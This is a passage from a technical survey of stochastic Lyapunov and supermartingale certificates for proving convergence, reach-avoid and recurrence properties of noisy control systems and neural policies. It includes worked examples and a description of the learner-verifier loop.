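(1 + K/a)e^(−aΔ) − K/a.

Let a = 1 and K = 3. A gap of 0.2 seconds between readings multiplies x by 0.27. A gap of 2 seconds multiplies it by −2.46, because the controller keeps acting on the old reading and overshoots. If one gap in ten is long, at random, the average of x² shrinks by a factor of 0.67 per reading and x almost surely tends to zero, but the average of x⁴ grows by a factor of 3.7 per reading.

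Kushner recommends the fastest-growing V that still falls on average, because it gives the best bound on excursions. With V = |x|ˢ, the probability that |x| ever doubles is at most 2⁻ˢ. For the system with factor 0.02, the bound is 25 per cent when s = 2 and below 10⁻⁶⁰ when s = 200. Once s exceeds about 240, V grows on average and the bound no longer applies.

### Shrinking more slowly near the goal

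Some systems slow down so much near the goal that V does not shrink by at least a fixed factor at every step. For example, the system x(t+1) = x(t)/(1 + x(t)) goes from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It tends to zero, but with V(x) = x, each step multiplies V by 1/(1 + x), which gets arbitrarily close to 1 as x approaches zero.

Kushner's stochastic Lyapunov conditions cover such cases. They require a function V ≥ 0 with

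E[V(next state)] − V(x) = −k(x), where k(x) ≥ 0.

As with ranking supermartingales, the expected decreases in V add up to at most V(x(0)), so k(x(t)) tends to zero almost surely. Further conditions are needed to conclude that x(t) approaches the goal.

One condition is that k is zero only at the goal, so that V decreases strictly everywhere else. The trajectory must also stay bounded, which a strict decrease does not guarantee. For example, a drone might halve its distance from its mark at each step when it is within 1 metre, but move 1 metre further away at each step otherwise. If x is the distance, the function V(x) = x/(1 + x²) decreases strictly everywhere except at zero, even as the drone escapes, because V is small far from the mark as well as near it. Requiring V to tend to infinity as the distance does is enough to rule out such escapes.

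The last condition is that k is continuous. Suppose a policy switches at x = 1, so that the next state is x/2 if x ≤ 1 and (1 + x)/2 otherwise. With V(x) = x, the decrease is strict everywhere except at 0. But from x = 2 the state moves to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, converging to 1 rather than 0. The decrease k(x) shrinks to zero as x approaches 1 from above but equals 0.5 at x = 1, so k is discontinuous there.

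Together, these conditions guarantee convergence to the goal. A bounded trajectory stays in some closed and bounded set. If we remove a small ball around the goal from that set, the continuous function k has a positive minimum on the rest. Since k(x(t)) tends to zero, the trajectory eventually stays inside the ball, however small the ball is. If the state space itself is closed and bounded, and the dynamics, the policy and V are continuous, then the trajectory is bounded and k is continuous, so we only need to check the strict decrease.

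V also does not have to fall at every step. Qin and colleagues prove convergence from a decrease over a fixed number of steps, provided that V never rises on average in between. Their example alternates between two kinds of step. One multiplies x₁ by 0.2 and leaves x₂ unchanged. The other leaves x₁ unchanged and multiplies x₂ by 0.8 with probability 0.4 or by 0.6 with probability 0.6. Here V is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. It may stay the same for one step, but after any two steps its expected value is at most 0.68 times what it was.

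In *A converse Lyapunov theorem for asymptotic stability in probability*, Teel, Hespanha and Subbaraman prove that, under mild conditions, a discrete-time system that is globally asymptotically stable in probability has a continuous Lyapunov function that decreases in expectation.

### Why the noise must vanish at the goal

None of these certificates can exist for a point goal if the noise there is persistent. Suppose

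x(t+1) = g(x(t)) + w(t),

where g is continuous and the disturbances are independent draws from the same distribution. As with the drone under uniform noise, x(t) could converge only if w(t) did too, and independent draws almost surely don't converge unless they are all the same number. A better policy changes only g, so it cannot help.

When noise enters in other ways, the system must stay at the goal once it gets there, for practically every disturbance. Kushner expected this to be uncommon. In his example, changes in manufacturing efficiency or demand keep disturbing a market price even at equilibrium.

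Kushner, in *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, shows what this does to the choice of target. A weight on a spring has position x₁ and velocity x₂, friction slows it down, and random forces push it. If the strength of the noise is σ|x₁| and σ² is below 2, the weight almost surely comes to rest at the origin, so the origin can be the target. If the strength is a constant σ, Kushner uses V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², whose expected rate of change is

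−x₁² − x₂² + σ².

V decreases only outside a circle of radius σ, so the target region must contain that circle. The smallest suitable region of the form V ≤ c extends about 1.6σ from the origin.

Noise can also fade with time. *Stochastic Approximation for Nonlinear Discrete Stochastic Control* (2023) covers this case with the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which applies as long as the average increases in V have a finite sum. If the gusts on the drone that halves its error had variance 0.01/t² at step t, the increases would add up to less than 0.017, and the drone would converge to its mark. An algorithm can make its noise fade this way by taking smaller and smaller steps, but wind doesn't weaken just because a drone has been flying for a long time.

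Overlooking this requirement leads to false claims of convergence. Chakarov and colleagues study a spoked wheel without a rim that rolls down a hill whose slope varies at random around 8 degrees. They conclude that it almost surely comes to rest. With their numbers, however, the square of its speed follows

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + c(t),

where c(t) depends on the slope, with a mean of about 0.037 and a standard deviation of about 0.009. From x = 0, the wheel would usually start rolling again at the next step. In the long run x fluctuates around 0.075 and converges to nothing.

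### Certifying a region instead of a point

Most noise does not vanish at the goal, so researchers studying learned policies usually certify a region around the goal. In an example from Lechner and colleagues, a neural policy brings a system with two state variables to a single point when there is no noise, but with noise the states are still scattered after 200 steps. The authors therefore require a target with an interior.

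Even when the noise vanishes at the goal, a neural certificate is hard to learn near it. V must be exactly zero at the goal, positive everywhere around it, and decrease on average at each step. Training achieves this only approximately. In the system with factor 0.02, suppose a network matches V(x) = x² to within 10⁻⁵. At x = 0.1, V falls by 0.0098 on average, so the error is too small to matter. At x = 0.001, V should fall by about 10⁻⁶, which is less than the error, so the network's output may rise instead. A more accurate network has the same problem closer to the goal. Lechner and colleagues report that some earlier methods for noise-free systems assume that a neighbourhood of the goal is stable, while others check the conditions only outside such a neighbourhood.

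A system can approach a region without entering it, just as it can approach a point without reaching it. Suppose that a landing zone covers |x| ≤ 0.3 and that, when a drone is outside it, each step multiplies the drone's distance from the edge by 0.5 + w, with w uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. The distance tends to zero but never reaches it, so the drone never enters the zone. If a drone that starts inside the zone stays where it is, the zone still meets Lechner and colleagues' definition of asymptotic stability.

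A ranking supermartingale proves that a system reaches its goal rather than only approaching it. If the available proof shows only that the distance to the goal tends to zero, a designer can apply it to a smaller region inside the goal. For example, a drone that approaches |x| ≤ 0.25 eventually enters |x| ≤ 0.3 and stays there.

### Neural Lyapunov control in 2025 and 2026

Neural Lyapunov control trains a controller together with a neural network that serves as its Lyapunov function, then checks the result with a solver. Much of this work still assumes no noise.

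Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, consider noise-free systems and build part of the certificate into the network's structure. Their most successful design is

V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|²,

where G is a network that changes the distance between any two points by a factor between 0.5 and 2. V is therefore exactly zero at the origin and lies between 0.125|x|² and 2|x|² everywhere, whatever the training does. Only the decrease of V remains to be checked.

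That check leaves out a small neighbourhood of the origin because the decrease there is too small to verify numerically. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that their method therefore does not establish asymptotic stability. Their theorem about regions of attraction assumes a decrease everywhere except at the origin, so the check does not prove that the system converges to the origin from the regions they report. With additional conditions, the check can show that the system ends up close to the origin.

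They tested the method on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables. For the pendulum, the structured network certified an average area of 132, compared with 60 for an ordinary quadratic function. When the solver extended the check beyond the training region, these areas grew to 821 and 324. For the vehicle, however, the quadratic function did better under the extended check, with an area of 56 compared with the network's 24.

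*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also uses a decrease condition without noise. It trains a controller that holds an iron ball at a fixed height in a magnetic field, a system with three state variables. The solver dReal, which checks nonlinear inequalities over whole regions, confirmed the Lyapunov conditions.

In *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) include noise but assume that it vanishes at the goal. They analyse a given system and do not train a controller. Their network approximates a function W that is 0 at the goal. Under suitable assumptions, W is below 1 exactly at the starting points from which the system has a positive probability of converging to the goal.

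Su and colleagues' example is an oscillator with two state variables, each disturbed by noise proportional to its own size. The trained network violates the Lyapunov condition near the origin, so they use a quadratic function there, computed from the linearised system, including its noise. They use the network to show that the state probably reaches a small ellipse around the origin, and the quadratic function to show that it probably converges from there. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a lower bound on the probability of convergence.

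In this example, noise also enlarges the set of starting points from which the oscillator can converge, because a disturbance can push the state into the noise-free region of attraction. Of 10,000 simulated trajectories starting from a point outside that region, more than 10 per cent converged.

Noise that depends on the state can even stabilise a system that would otherwise diverge. In the betting game, the fortune would grow forever if every round multiplied it by the average factor of 1.05, but the noise drives it to zero. *Utilization of noise for the control of a class of non-linear systems* (2025) studies controllers that deliberately apply such noise. In a test with a ten-neuron approximation, its analysis correctly predicted the minimum and maximum noise strengths at which the system is stable.

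## Guarantees with probability below one

From some starting points, the noisy oscillator that Su and colleagues studied converges on some runs but not others. When the outcome is random, a proof can give at most a lower bound p on the probability of success that holds from every permitted starting state.

Many tasks are *reach-avoid* tasks, in which the system succeeds if it enters the target T at some time without entering an unsafe state first. What happens after it reaches T does not count. Suppose a drone is trying to land in strong wind. It starts 5 metres from the landing pad, and there is a power line 20 metres from the pad. Each step takes the drone 1 metre closer to the pad with probability 0.6 and 1 metre farther away with probability 0.4. Fifteen consecutive steps away from the pad would carry it into the power line, so a safe landing is not certain.

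### One function for arriving and avoiding

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this property, the reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions for some fixed ε > 0:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 at every permitted starting state.
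3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. At every state outside T where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε.

The first three conditions are those of a stochastic barrier function. The fourth adds the steady fall of a ranking supermartingale.

To prove the bound, we follow V along a trajectory until the system enters T or V reaches 1/(1 − p). V starts at 1 or less, so by the argument for ranking supermartingales, one of these almost surely happens, after at most 1/ε steps on average. The stopped values form a nonnegative supermartingale, so by the maximal inequality V reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. On almost all other trajectories, the system enters T with V below 1/(1 − p) throughout, so it meets no unsafe state on the way. The system therefore reaches T safely with probability at least p.

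For p = 0.99, the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 100. Let x be the drone's distance from the pad in metres, and let V(x) = 1.4^(x − 5). V is 1 at the start and 1.4¹⁵, or about 156, at the power line. Each step multiplies V on average by 0.6/1.4 + 0.4 × 1.4 ≈ 0.989. The expected decrease in V is smallest 1 metre from the pad, at about 0.0030, so the fourth condition holds with ε = 0.0029. The drone lands safely with probability at least 0.99.

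The exact probability is 1 − (1.5⁵ − 1)/(1.5²⁰ − 1), or 99.80 per cent, but the best lower bound this V can give is 1 − 1/156, or 99.36 per cent. A better V is the probability of hitting the line first plus 0.00001 times the expected remaining flight time, with the sum rescaled to equal 1 at the start. On average, the probability stays constant and the expected time falls by 1 per step, so the sum falls steadily and gives a lower bound of 99.78 per cent.

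Leaving out one of the two sets recovers the earlier certificates:

| Certificate | Unsafe set | Target | Condition on the expected change of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | yes | yes | falls by at least ε outside T, up to the level 1/(1 − p) |
| Ranking supermartingale | none | yes | falls by at least ε everywhere outside T |
| Stochastic barrier function | yes | none | does not rise, up to the level 1/(1 − p) |

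In the last row, ε must be 0. If V had to fall steadily and there were no target at which to stop, almost every trajectory would eventually reach the level 1/(1 − p), which contradicts the maximal inequality for any p above 0.

As with stochastic barrier functions, p must be below 1 if there is an unsafe set. Žikelić and colleagues also assume that the system never leaves a closed and bounded state space, which is usually false under Gaussian gusts. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, point out that the theorem fails without this assumption. They fix this by also requiring V to be at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside the region that the proof covers.

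### Stochastic invariants

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, give a method that also covers recurrence, reach-and-remain and convergence. It splits the proof into two parts:

- Find a region I such that the property holds almost surely on trajectories that never leave I.
- Show that the system stays in I forever with probability at least p.

The method proves that the property holds with probability at least p by combining a bound on the chance of leaving a region I, called a *stochastic invariant*, with a certificate that the property holds almost surely if the system stays in I. The bound comes from a stochastic barrier function V₀ with I as the safe set, scaled to be at least 1 outside I. The system then leaves I with probability at most V₀(x₀), which must be no more than 1 − p. Any of the earlier certificates can be used for the almost-sure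 part, and its conditions need to hold only inside I.

Consider a patrol robot that should return to its dock infinitely often but may break down before it gets going.

| State | Next state | V₀ | V₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | *start* 0.4, *work* 0.4, *broken* 0.2 | 1/3 | 3 |
| *work* | *work* 0.5, *dock* 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| *dock* | *work* 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *broken* | *broken* 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the robot leaves *start*, it is twice as likely to get to work as to break down, so it ends in *broken* with probability one third. Let I contain the other three states. At *start*, the expected next value of V₀ is 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1 = 1/3, which equals its current value, so the robot stays in I with probability at least two thirds. Inside I, V₁ satisfies the recurrence rule because it falls by 1 on average at *start* and *work*, and rises by 2 at *dock*. A robot that stays in I therefore almost surely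 keeps returning to its dock. This proves recurrence with probability at least two thirds, and the exact probability is two thirds. The recurrence rule alone can't prove anything here, because no function can keep falling in *broken*.

The same method gives upper bounds if we apply it to the opposite property. Using the region {*start*, *broken*} and a function that is 2/3 at *start*, 0 at *broken* and 1 elsewhere, we can prove that the robot has a probability of at least 1/3 of never docking, and therefore a probability of at most 2/3 of docking.

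Abate and colleagues prove that the method works for every shift-invariant property, meaning one that doesn't change when you delete a finite beginning of the trajectory. Some region I gives the exact probability in a finite system, and some region comes as close to it as desired in a general system.

To see why, let h(x) be the probability that the property holds from state x. Along almost every trajectory, h tends to 1 if the property holds and to 0 if it does not. Choose a small c > 0 and let I be the set of states where h exceeds c. On a trajectory that stays in I, h cannot tend to 0, so the property almost surely holds. A trajectory that leaves I reaches a state from which the property has probability at most c. The probability of leaving I and still satisfying the property is therefore at most c, so the method loses no more than c. In a finite system, h has a smallest positive value.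 If c is below that value, a trajectory that leaves I reaches a state where h is 0, so the method loses nothing.

An example from Abate and colleagues shows the loss in an infinite system. A gambler starts with $10, wins $1 with probability 0.51 or loses $1 with probability 0.49 in each round, and stops when broke. The probability of ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or 67.03 per cent. If the set I contains all amounts below a ceiling y, the method proves that the probability of ruin is at least 62 per cent for y = 50, 66 per cent for y = 100 and 67.02 per cent for y = 200.

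The ranking function in this proof is y − x (or 0 above the ceiling), which falls by 0.02 per round on average because the gambler tends to get richer. Although it falls as the gambler moves away from ruin, it only has to show that the gambler cannot stay strictly between 0 and y forever. A gambler who never reaches the ceiling must therefore go broke.

Abate and colleagues call their supermartingale certificate the first for bounding the probability of any ω-regular property, but they share that credit with Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, whose method appeared in the same year.

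Like reach, reach-avoid is not shift-invariant. The remedy is to treat arrival as the end of the run, so that the system counts as staying in T from then on. Without this step, a proof may require the system to stay safe forever, even after it arrives. Suppose the drone that halves its error starts 0.8 metres from its mark, with limits at 1 metre and Gaussian gusts of standard deviation 0.1. The probability that it crosses a limit before coming within 0.3 metres of the mark is only about one in a billion. But its probability of staying within the limits forever is zero, so a proof that requires this can guarantee nothing.

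### Staying after arrival

A reach-avoid guarantee allows the system to leave the target at once and crash. A reach-avoid-stay guarantee also bounds the probability that the system remains in the target after arriving. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* gives a rule for this in continuous time, with four levels of one function V:

α_S < β_S < α_RA < β_RA.

The function V is nonnegative, at most α_RA at the start and at least β_RA at unsafe states. The set where V ≤ β_S lies inside the target. Wherever V is between α_S and β_RA, its expected rate of change is negative. The required rate of decrease may shrink over time, for example as 1/(1 + t), as long as its integral over all time is infinite. The sets may also move, which allows for moving obstacles.

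By the theorem, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − α_RA/β_RA, and it then stays with probability at least 1 − α_S/β_S. If α_RA = 200, β_RA = 2,000, α_S = 1 and β_S = 100, these bounds are 0.9 and 0.99, and both events occur together with probability at least 0.89.

The bound on staying does not follow from these conditions, because they put no limit on V below α_S. Consider a state x between 0 and 10 that obeys

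dx = x(1 − x) dt + x(1 − x/10) dW,

where W is Brownian motion. Let V(x) = x, with levels 2, 4, 5 and 9. The target is x ≤ 4, the unsafe set is x ≥ 9 and the start is x = 5. The expected rate of change of V is x(1 − x), which is at most −2 from x = 2 upwards, so all the conditions hold. The theorem would give a probability of at least one half of staying in the target. Near 0, however, ln x rises at an average rate of about ½, so the state cannot settle there. It visits every level between 0 and 10 infinitely often and almost surely keeps leaving the target.

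The stabilizing ranking supermartingales of Ansaripour and colleagues have the same gap, and the same added condition fixes it. If V also does not rise on average where V is below α_S, the bound 1 − α_S/β_S holds for all time.

### Conditions that always have a solution

Some certificate conditions have no solution even for systems that are likely to reach the target safely. Cao and colleagues compare five sets of reach-avoid conditions. Three use a function V that bounds the chance of failure from above or tracks progress. The other two use a function h that bounds the chance of success from below. The value of h must be at least p at the start, at most 1 in T and at most 0 at unsafe states.

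| Conditions | Main requirement before arrival | Main limitation | Convex search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant plus ranking function | the system may stay safe forever, and a second function falls steadily outside T | useless if the system eventually leaves the safe set | yes |
| Additive reach-avoid supermartingale | V falls by a fixed amount | needs a region that the system never leaves | no |
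| Multiplicative reach-avoid supermartingale | V falls by a fixed factor | needs a region that the system never leaves | no |
| Discounted success function | h is at most γ times its expected next value | γ < 1 must be close to 1 | yes, for fixed γ |
| Success function with a helper | h does not fall on average, and a bounded helper rises by at least h | needs two functions | yes |

In a convex search, the average of two solutions is also a solution, which lets standard optimisation software search a family of polynomials efficiently. The search for a reach-avoid supermartingale V is not convex, because the region where V must decrease depends on V itself.

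In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the system drifts through its target and then out of the safe set. Using an invariant plus a ranking function, their program could not certify a 15 per cent probability of success with polynomials of degree 8, or 65 per cent with degree 16. In a second example, where the system can stay safe, the program certified 90 per cent using the same conditions.

The discount factor γ prevents a success function h from being positive at a position where a drone hovers forever short of its target. If we only required h not to fall on average, h = 1 at that position would satisfy the requirement. With γ = 0.9, h there can be at most 0.9 times itself, so it cannot be positive. The helper function has the same effect, because it would have to keep rising while the drone hovers, which a bounded function cannot do.

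Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, shows that a barrier function proving safety with probability at least p exists exactly when the true probability is at least p, because the probability of ever leaving the safe set is itself such a function. For reach-avoid, the undiscounted conditions are exact if the system almost surely either reaches the target or leaves the safe set. Without that assumption, the discounted conditions have a solution for every p strictly below the true probability, provided that the discount factor γ is close enough to 1.

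The best discounted function is the average of γ^τ over all runs, where τ is the arrival time and failed runs count as zero. For the landing drone, this is 21 per cent when γ = 0.9, 97.4 per cent when γ = 0.999 and 99.6 per cent when γ = 0.9999.

This existence result covered a single starting state, and Cao and colleagues still listed the case of many starting states as open in December 2025. In *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, Xue (2026) says that a joint paper with Luke Ong settled it for closed and bounded starting sets. The functions in that result may have jumps, which makes them hard to compute. Xue proves that a polynomial is enough if the true probability exceeds p at every permitted start, the relevant states are bounded, and the noise spreads the next state out in every direction. The margin above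 p leaves room for the error in approximating a function with jumps by a polynomial.

In Xue's first example, the lowest success rate in simulations from 10,000 starting states, with 10,000 runs each, was 84.45 per cent. The search certified 83 per cent using a polynomial of degree 16 and γ = 0.9999. With γ = 0.9, it could not certify even 70 per cent at any degree up to 20. In a second example, the search certified 55 per cent, and the simulated rate was 58.15 per cent.

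The condition on the noise excludes many mechanical systems. If gusts change only a drone's velocity, its present position and velocity determine its next position exactly, so the noise does not spread the next state in every direction. A polynomial that satisfies the inequalities still proves the bound for such a drone, but the theorem does not guarantee that one exists. The theorem also does not specify what degree to try, and higher degrees quickly require much more computation. A polynomial of degree 16 has 153 coefficients in two variables and 74,613 in six.

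Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, proves a similar result for continuous time, again for noise that acts in every direction. One example can be solved exactly:

dx = −x dt + (√2/2) x dW,

where the target is |x| ≤ 0.1, the safe set is |x| < 1, and the start is between 0.7 and 0.9. The state almost surely tends to 0, but from 0.9 it reaches the target before the boundary at 1 with a probability of only 40.95 per cent. The search certified 40.8 per cent with a polynomial of degree 8. In a two-dimensional example with an exact probability of 98.46 per cent, it certified 98 per cent.

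### One endless run or a thousand short ones

A guarantee of 0.99 over infinite time covers a single unending run, whereas a guarantee of 0.99 per episode applies separately to each run between resets. Over 1,000 episodes with independent noise, the per-episode guarantee allows up to ten failures on average. The delivery robot's chance of getting through the crowd in all 1,000 episodes without a failure could be as low as 1 in 23,000.

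The difference comes from the resets. On almost every infinite run that stays safe, the probability of any future failure, recomputed from the current state, tends to zero. A reset puts the robot back in a starting state, which raises that probability to its initial value.

To guarantee 1,000 safe landings in a row with probability 0.99, each landing must succeed with probability 0.99^(1/1,000), or about 0.99999. The value of a reach-avoid supermartingale would then have to be about 100,000 times as large at the power line as at the start. No certificate can prove this bound for the landing drone, because its true probability of landing safely is 0.998. With the same policy and wind, the drone could reach 0.99999 only if the power line were at least 34 metres from the pad instead of 20.

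## Finding and checking certificates for neural policies

A power of 1.4 was enough to certify the landing drone. Neural policies rarely allow such a simple formula, so researchers usually train a second neural network to serve as the certificate V. Training only pushes V towards meeting the conditions at a finite sample of states, so a proof needs a separate check that covers every state.

### The learner-verifier loop

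Lechner and colleagues alternate between two programs. The learner trains a candidate V, and the verifier tries to prove that V is a ranking supermartingale. Both know the dynamics f, the policy and the distribution of the noise. The loop works like this:

1. Lay a grid over the states outside the target, and simulate N next states from each grid point.
2. Train V so that its average over the simulated next states is lower than its present value by a required margin. The loss is zero at grid points where V falls far enough, and grows with the shortfall elsewhere.
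3. At each grid point, compute an upper bound on the true expected next value of V, and check that V still falls by the margin.
4. If every grid point passes, stop, because V is a certificate. Otherwise, simulate N more next states from each point that failed (a counterexample), and return to step 2.

Simulated samples affect only the training, so an unrepresentative sample can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. If a rare gust never appears in the simulations, the learner may propose a bad candidate, but the verifier will reject it because the verifier's upper bound includes that gust.

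Failure is harder to interpret. If the time limit runs out, the program returns "unknown". The policy may be bad, but the training may also have got stuck or the grid may have been too coarse.

The verifier does not have to check that V is nonnegative. A continuous function on a closed and bounded state space has a minimum, and adding a constant to V raises that minimum to zero without changing how much V falls. Žikelić and colleagues cannot shift V this way, because their reach-avoid certificate must also stay below 1 at the start. Instead, they pass the network's output y through ln(1 + eʸ), which is always positive.

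### From grid points to every state

The margin in step 2 is what extends the check from the grid to the states in between. Suppose that every state x is within a distance τ, called the mesh, of some grid point g, where distance means the sum of the differences in each coordinate. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and V. Going from g to x then changes

- the action by at most L_π τ,
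- the next state, under the same disturbance, by at most L_f (L_π + 1) τ, because both the state and the action have changed,
- the next value of V by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1) τ,
- the present value of V by at most L_V τ.

The expected fall of V at x is therefore smaller than the fall at g by at most τK, where

K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

If the expected next value of V is below V(g) − τK at every grid point g, then V falls on average at every state outside the target. There are finitely many grid points, so the smallest amount by which the expected decrease in V exceeds τK is positive and serves as the ε of the ranking supermartingale.

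For example, the drone that halves its error has dynamics x + u + w and policy u = −0.5x, so L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5. With V(x) = |x|, L_V = 1 and K = 2.5. Under uniform noise on [−0.1, 0.1], V falls by 0.5|x| on average outside the target |x| ≤ 0.3, so by at least 0.15. The check succeeds if 2.5τ is below 0.15, so τ must be below 0.06. About 160 grid points then cover the range from −10 to 10.

This grid is finer than necessary, because the fall 0.5|x| changes by only 0.5 per metre, a fifth of K. The formula overestimates this rate because it adds the effect of the state to the effect of the action, while a good policy makes them cancel. A grid five times too fine hardly matters for one variable, but for six variables it has 5⁶ = 15,625 times as many points as necessary.

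The Lipschitz constants of the networks add to the problem. A standard bound multiplies together the largest column sum of absolute weights from each layer. It is quick to compute but can be far above the network's steepest actual slope. The learner's loss therefore penalizes large constants, since a flatter V allows a coarser grid.

A grid point can also fail the check if V falls there by less than τK. In that case, a finer grid will help, but more training may not. Žikelić and colleagues refine the grid in every round of the loop.

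### Averaging a network over the noise

Step 3 requires the average of V over all possible disturbances, and for a neural network there is no formula for that average. A sample mean would give only a statistical estimate. The verifier instead divides the range of the disturbance into cells, finds an upper bound on V in each cell, and averages these bounds:

E[V(next state)] ≤ Σ P(cell) × (upper bound on V over the cell).

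Suppose the drone is at 0, where the true average of |w| is 0.05. With four cells of width 0.05, the largest values of |w| in the cells are 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, so the bound is their average, 0.075. With twenty cells, the bound is 0.055.

Interval arithmetic gives the upper bound on V in each cell. It passes a range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a − 3b + 1), with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5. Then 2a is between 0 and 2, and −3b is between −1.5 and 0. Adding 1 gives a sum between −0.5 and 3, so the output is between 0 and 3. The true output is always inside the computed range, but the range may be wider than necessary. For a − a, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1, because it treats the two terms as independent. Smaller cells reduce this error.

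Gaussian noise is unbounded, so Lechner and colleagues first express it as a function of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Dividing that interval into equal cells divides the noise into ranges of equal probability. The outermost ranges still contain arbitrarily large noise values, and V has an upper bound there only because the state space is bounded.

They tested the method's bounds at 100 random states of a pendulum, comparing each bound with an average over 1,000 simulated next states. The bounds were close to the averages with a modest number of cells, and got closer as the cells shrank.

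### The cost of more dimensions

Under the distance used above, the centre of a d-dimensional cube with side s is ds/2 from its corners, so a mesh of τ requires cubes with side 2τ/d. If the state space has sides of length 1 and τ = 0.01, the grid has 100² = 10,000 points with two state variables and 300⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁴, with six. A computer that checks a million points per second would take a hundredth of a second on the first grid and 23 years on the second.

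Noise multiplies this computation. If every state variable has its own disturbance and the verifier divides each disturbance into ten intervals, each grid point requires 100 network evaluations for a system with two state variables and a million for a system with six. Six variables can describe a drone's position and velocity in three dimensions, but not its tilt or rotation.

Ansaripour and colleagues point out that the computation their check requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables but only linearly with the size of the policy network. They can therefore use networks as large as those common in reinforcement learning for control.

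### The first experiments

Lechner and colleagues tested the loop on a linear system with bounded actions and on an inverted pendulum, which a motor must balance upright. Each task had two state variables. The noise was triangular, so its density peaked at zero and fell linearly to zero at a fixed maximum size. They first trained the policies, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The loop found a certificate for the linear system after four rounds and 559 seconds with a mesh of 0.002, and for the pendulum after two rounds and 176 seconds with a mesh of 0.01.

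Both certificates prove that the system reaches the target with probability one. Žikelić and colleagues then used the loop for reach-avoid supermartingales and trained the policy together with V. Their experiments cover the same two kinds of system and a collision-avoidance task with two obstacles. The table gives the highest reach-avoid probability they could prove.

| Task | Reaching and avoiding together | Reaching first, safety afterwards | Weak policy, only V trained | Weak policy, both trained |
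|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% | none | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | none | none |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none | none | 80.9% |

For the "safety afterwards" column, they trained an ordinary ranking supermartingale without using the unsafe states in training. They then rescaled it and calculated a probability from its lowest value at an unsafe state. Such a function need not be high at unsafe states, so the bound is weak. For the pendulum, training for both requirements at once nearly doubled the probability bound they could prove.

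Ansaripour and colleagues later used the loop for targets that the system can leave again. It took 3,660 seconds for the linear system and 2,619 for the pendulum, each with a grid of about four million points. As explained earlier, their certificates prove only recurrence, although the paper concludes that the systems settle.

Their targets were also very large, covering 98 per cent of the state space for the pendulum and 97 per cent for the linear system. The pendulum's target excludes only two narrow strips at the edge of the modelled range, where the pendulum is moving outwards. However, each certificate also identifies a smaller region inside the target, and the system keeps returning to that region too.

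### Training the policy and the certificate together

Joint training can stall because each network's task depends on the other. V starts out random, and its lowest point may be far from the target. Moving to states where V is low reduces the loss, so the policy may learn to steer to that point. V cannot fall any further there, so the loss stays positive whatever the policy does. If training then changes V, the policy has to relearn where to steer.

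Žikelić and colleagues also blame the different scales of the terms in the loss. Proving a probability of 0.99 requires V to be at least 100 at unsafe states, while V may only have to fall by a small fraction of 1 per step. A large error in one term can then outweigh the others.

With pre-training, the search for V starts from a policy that already does roughly the right thing. Žikelić and colleagues pre-train using PPO, normally for 100 iterations, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. Like Ansaripour and colleagues, they also add a loss term that pulls the lowest point of V into the target, which they found sometimes stops the policy from drifting away from its goal.

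The last two columns of the table give results for policies trained with only 20 iterations of PPO. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it found certificates for two of them, so the certificate conditions had helped to repair those policies. It still failed on the pendulum, and Žikelić and colleagues conclude that the method needs a decent starting policy.

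More pre-training does not always give a better result. On the linear system, the weaker starting policy led to a proven success probability of 96.7 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent for the stronger one. These percentages are what one search managed to prove, so they do not rank the policies by their true probability of success.

### Logarithmic certificates

A high probability p is hard to certify on a grid because V must rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p), which makes it very steep near the unsafe set. K contains a single constant L_V, so that steepness determines the mesh everywhere. The landing drone's certificate V(x) = 1.4^(x − 5) rises by 52 per metre at the power line but falls by only 0.0030 per step when the drone is 1 metre from the pad. The drone's steps do not depend on its position, so K is twice L_V, or 104, and the mesh must be below 0.0030/104 ≈ 0.00003 metres.

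Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, build on reach-avoid supermartingales and also check them with a grid and Lipschitz constants. In a logarithmic certificate, the network represents W = ln V. A limited change in W is a limited ratio in V, so the margin becomes a factor. It is enough that at every grid point g

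E[V(next state)] < e^(−τK′) V(g),  where K′ = L_W (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

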